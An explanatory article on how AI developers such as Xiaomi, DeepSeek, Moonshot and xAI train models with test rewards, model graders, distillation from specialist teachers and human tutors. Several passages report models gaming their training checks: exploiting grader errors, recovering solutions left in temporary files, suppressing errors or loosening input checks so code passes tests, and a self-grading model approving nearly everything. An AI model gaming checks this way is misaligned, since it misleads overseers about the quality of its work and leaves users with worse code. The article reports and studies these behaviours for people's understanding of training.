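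The amount of feedback doesn't by itself determine how easily a model can exploit it. Scale AI's two graders used the same rubrics and gave a verdict on every criterion, yet exploitation grew with one and stayed roughly level with the other. In Tan's experiments, credit for compiling gave the model more feedback but could not expose a weak specification, because it came from the same checker. Extra feedback closes a loophole when it comes from a source that can detect what the first check missed, such as a reader who knows what the task was for. Once that feedback becomes part of the reward, the model starts to exploit its errors too, so developers still need some graders they use only for checking.

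## What developers disclose about their training and their human tutors

Developers that describe their recent training in detail combine pass-fail rewards with richer feedback. The fullest account is *MiMo-V2.6*, which the Chinese company Xiaomi published in October 2026. It covers Pro, a model with about a trillion parameters, and Flash, which has 310 billion. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts, averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. Programming made up 68% of the tasks, and most of the rest involved visual design or tool use. During reinforcement learning, Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%.

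### Grading the attempts that pass

For programming tasks, Xiaomi starts from a pass-fail reward based on tests. It adds model graders, but mainly to distinguish between attempts that already pass. On some of the easier tasks, an agent first compares several old attempts and writes two rubrics, one for the finished program and one for how the model worked. A grader then scores each new attempt against both:

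reward = test result × program score × behaviour score

The reward is the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) multiplied by the grader's two scores. An attempt that passes the tests with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.72, and one that passes with 0.6 and 0.5 earns 0.30. An attempt that fails the tests earns nothing, whatever its scores. If the three numbers were added instead, a model could make up for a failed test with high scores. The scores also provide a training signal when all 16 attempts pass.

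On the other programming tasks, a grader reads all the attempts in a group together and ranks the ones that passed by, for example, whether a change is precise, avoids side effects and fits the existing code. The training program then moves some of the advantage from worse passes to better ones. Xiaomi subtracts the group's mean reward here without dividing by the standard deviation, so if eight of the 16 attempts pass, each pass starts with an advantage of +0.5. If the four better passes keep full weight and the other four get half, rescaling to preserve the total gives the better four +0.67 each and the others +0.33. The failures stay at −0.5.

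Xiaomi tested this ranking by training Flash on programming tasks with and without it. Without the ranking, attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving steadily. With it, the pass rate kept rising through step 52. This matched comparison used a much larger model than most experiments do, but it was a single pair of runs. The grader also prefers small changes, so a simple penalty on length might have produced part of the benefit.

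Separate audits found that models trained without the ranking increasingly wrote code that was more likely to pass but harder to maintain, for example by suppressing errors or loosening the checks on a program's input. The paper gives no counts, but the trend is consistent with the finding by Wang and colleagues that passing tests is a poor guide to which code users keep.

Neither method helps with a programming task that the model never solves, because both need at least one passing attempt. Xiaomi relies more on model graders where tests can't define success. In office-style work, code checks some yes-or-no criteria and a model judges the others. For websites and other visual designs, a grader first applies a rubric and later also compares the finished designs within a group.

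Reinforcement learning for Pro cost $2.6 million. Grading took 12.7% of that, or about $330,000, while generating the attempts and updating the model each took roughly half of the rest. These three shares add up to the full $2.6 million, so that total excludes the cost of creating the tasks.

That work included extensive checks on the verifiers. For programming tasks, one agent made four attempts and another judged whether the tests had accepted a wrong solution or rejected a right one. A third agent looked for ways to cheat, such as recovering a solution left in temporary files, and Xiaomi kept closing these loopholes until the agent found no more. Graders still confirmed cheating during training, but it stayed below 2% of attempts. In a single training step, 2% would be about 500 attempts.

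In cybersecurity tasks, the model had to write an input that triggers a particular known bug. A large program can crash in dozens of ways, so much depended on how the verifier defined a pass. An existing benchmark accepted any input that crashed the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one, which can reject a correct answer if the repair was incomplete. Xiaomi's verifier instead compares the type and location of the crash with the original bug report.

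### Several teachers for one model

A developer that wants one model to do well in many subjects can train it on all of them together, or train a specialist model in each and combine the specialists. Several developers now combine them with on-policy distillation, using a different teacher for each subject.

DeepSeek used this method to replace an entire stage of training. Its V3.2 model had gone through reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects. For the next generation, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company fine-tuned separate specialists and trained each with GRPO. More than ten of these models then taught a single student, which minimised a weighted sum of its differences from them:

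loss = w₁ × KL(student ‖ teacher 1) + w₂ × KL(student ‖ teacher 2) + …

KL is the reverse KL divergence, and each weight w reflects its teacher's importance. DeepSeek says that this avoids the performance loss that often occurs when developers mix subjects in reinforcement learning or merge several models' parameters. It gives no figures when explaining the change.

DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, because grading only the token the student wrote often made training unstable. Li and colleagues had found that one token per position worked about as well, but they tested a single teacher with small models. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that ignoring the other tokens may do more damage when many specialists teach one model.

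Other developers have adopted similar procedures:

- Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K2* (2025) in a joint stage of reinforcement learning. A year later it published *Kimi K3* (2026), on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Third-party notes on *Kimi K3* list nine specialists, which differ in subject and in how long they reason, followed by distillation from all of them.
- Kuaishou divided the work of a programming agent into five areas, including web development and the use of a terminal. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in each area, and then distillation into one model.
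- Zhipu trained one model in successive stages, for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general conversation. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a final round of distillation across the stages limited the loss of earlier skills.
- Microsoft trained three specialists for its MAI-Thinking-1 model, as The Batch's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* reports. It merged them by fine-tuning and then used more reinforcement learning to improve safety and style.

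A student model can retain most of its teachers' abilities. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that an earlier student matched or exceeded its strongest teacher in most areas on mathematics and programming tests. The teachers in these releases had usually learned their subjects through reinforcement learning, so distillation transferred abilities that this training had already produced.

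Xiaomi has also combined the two signals in a single update. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives the rule for MiMo-V2.5:

advantage of a token = teacher's grade + α × advantage from the attempt's result

Suppose the teacher's grade for a token is zero, but the attempt fails and gets an advantage of −0.58 for its result. With α set to 0.5, the token gets −0.29. The student can become less likely to repeat a mistake that its teacher would also have made, so the teacher no longer sets a fixed limit on the student's performance.

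For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi returned to reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects and then added distillation. A teacher's grades become less reliable as the student's text gets longer, so in part of the distillation stage the student writes only one turn at a time. Xiaomi takes a recorded session and has the student start from the point before each of the model's turns and write the next one. A session with 50 model turns provides 50 short exercises, and the student never drifts far from the record before the teacher grades it.

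This stage also covers work for which Xiaomi had no reliable reward, such as long projects in game development and scientific research. The teachers learned this kind of work from synthetic demonstrations, so the student depends on the quality of those demonstrations. Pro's DeepSWE score was 71.9% after distillation, about the same as before, so the stage seems to have broadened the model without improving its programming.

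### Where people come in

At Xiaomi's scale, people can't grade the attempts. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 4,200 hours to grade a single training step, or roughly two years of full-time work. Xiaomi's employees contributed earlier, by supplying requests from their everyday programming, which agents turned into tasks with tests. The company also licensed tasks from data vendors, but it does not say how many tasks came from each source.

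DeepSeek has also reduced the role of human judgement. For tasks without a verifier, it used to train a reward model on people's choices. In DeepSeek-V4, the model being trained grades attempts against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. The company says this produces robust scores with only a "minimal" set of human annotations, but its account of the method doesn't include the number of annotations or how it measured robustness. When Dash and colleagues let a model grade itself in a similar way, it began approving nearly everything, and stopped when they added examples with known verdicts. DeepSeek's human annotations may serve the same purpose, in which case even a few could matter a great deal.

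According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reading notes, Moonshot trained its model with pass-fail rewards for mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, and a reward based on the model's criticism of its own work.

OpenAI discloses much less. The Batch reports that the company trained its GPT-5.6 models with reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning that led to a successful result. The training data came from the public web, licensed sources, users and human trainers. OpenAI has not published the details of its data or methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the trainers mainly wrote examples, judged answers or created tasks. Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI was more exact about the shares of human and model feedback, but it describes a much older assistant.

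| Model | Automatic checks | Model graders | Contribution from people | Specialist teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6 | Tests, code checks, crash reports | Rubrics, ranking of passing attempts | Employees' requests, tasks from vendors | Some trained with rewards, some on demonstrations |
| Kimi K2 and K3 | Pass-fail checks (K2) | Self-criticism with a rubric (K2) | – | Nine (K3) |
| GPT-5.6 | Reward for a successful result | – | Data from trainers and users | – |
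| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and tests | The model itself, with rubrics | "Minimal" annotation | More than ten |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Correct answers, tests | – | – | Three |

A dash means that no detail is available here, not that the developer did without the method.

These recipes show what engineers expected to help, but apart from Xiaomi's test of its ranking, developers rarely report a training run with one part left out. A developer in a competitive market has good reason to include any signal that looks worth adding, even if the model might have done nearly as well without it. Companies also learn from each other's papers, so the spread of distillation from several teachers is weaker evidence that it helps than it would be if each company had discovered the method independently.

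### xAI's AI tutors

Most developers rely heavily on contractors from outside firms for human training data, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a large team of its own. Its AI tutors sort raw data and explain the context so that Grok can learn from it. According to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, specialist tutors also label and annotate material in the company's software and supply their own data, including audio recordings and video sessions.

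On the evening of 12 September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 of these workers by email. It kept paying them until their contracts ended, or until 30 November at the latest, but cut off their access to its systems immediately. The Decoder puts the loss at a third of the annotation team, which implies a team of about 1,500. Most of the dismissed workers were generalists. Shortly before the dismissals, the company had made staff take skills tests that were supposed to determine their future roles.

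xAI announced at the same time that it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as science, medicine and finance. The Decoder interpreted the change as part of a wider trend, in which AI systems gradually take over the cheap mass annotation that helped to build them. This is plausible, since model graders now do much of the work that raters once did, but xAI published no comparison of Grok's performance with and without the generalists' work.

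From the start of 2026, the company recruited accountants, scientists, finance experts and comedians. It also looked for bankers and private-credit lenders, hoping to make Grok more attractive to Wall Street. But it dismissed more tutors in early March, while also cutting staff in other teams.

In June, xAI stopped hiring tutors. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg, in a report Perfil carried in Spanish, that this was at least partly because the personnel department was overloaded and often couldn't process new candidates. They said the pause was temporary and that hundreds of tutors were still working in the United States and elsewhere. xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

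The company was also reorganising at the time. It had merged with Musk's SpaceX four months earlier, and SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public. The person in charge of training in medicine, law and science had left in April, and the head of the finance tutors had also left. The Daily Tribune reported that Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink business, had replaced Diego Pasini as head of the whole team.

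On 22 July 2026, under the name SpaceXAI, the company advertised for someone to train new tutors so that the team could "scale rapidly" (xAI's *Onboarding & Training Specialist* (2026)). The advertised salary of $76,000 to $138,000 is for this trainer, not for the tutors. The advertisement shows that the company intended to hire more tutors, but not how many it hired.

It's hard to tell whether xAI kept its promise to increase its number of specialists tenfold, because the reports don't give the starting number. About 1,000 members of the annotation team would have remained after the cuts of September 2025. The report of "hundreds" of tutors in June 2026 suggests that the whole team had not grown since the cuts and had perhaps shrunk.

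### What spending on experts can show

None of these reports gives the number, pay or total cost of the contractors who work for xAI's competitors. The figures for InstructGPT's contractors and for the data budgets that Lambert describes are older or concern smaller projects, so they don't show what a leading developer spends on experts in 2026.

Companies that sell training data have studied its value, but they profit from a high estimate, so their results are more convincing when they go against that interest. For example, Scale AI found in *Rubrics as Rewards* that criteria written by a model can match those written by people. This suggests that a developer can save on rubric-writing, although somebody still has to supply a good reference answer.

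Developers who keep paying for human input evidently expect it to be worth the price. Their spending doesn't show how much that input improves a model, because the computing power, tasks and algorithms also change from one version to the next. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the experts' data and once with the same money spent on something else.

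xAI's cuts and its pause in hiring are just as hard to interpret. If the personnel department couldn't process candidates, the pause says little about how useful the tutors were. The March dismissals came amid cuts in other teams, so they may have had more to do with costs than with the value of tutoring.

The move from generalists to specialists could reflect either of two views. One is that people remain necessary, and developers need better-qualified ones as models improve because an ordinary reader can no longer find the mistakes in a tax calculation or a diagnosis. The other is that the human role is narrowing, and models have taken over the general work and will later take over the specialist work. DeepSeekMath-V2, which ended its training without human experts, gives some support to the second view in mathematics.

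The size of a company's tutoring team can't show whether developers are relying less on human tutors. A developer might need fewer hours from mathematicians each year while hiring its first bankers and comedians, so its total spending on people could stay level even as their role in each subject shrank. A better measure would be the number of expert hours needed to reach a given standard in one subject, compared across several generations of models.
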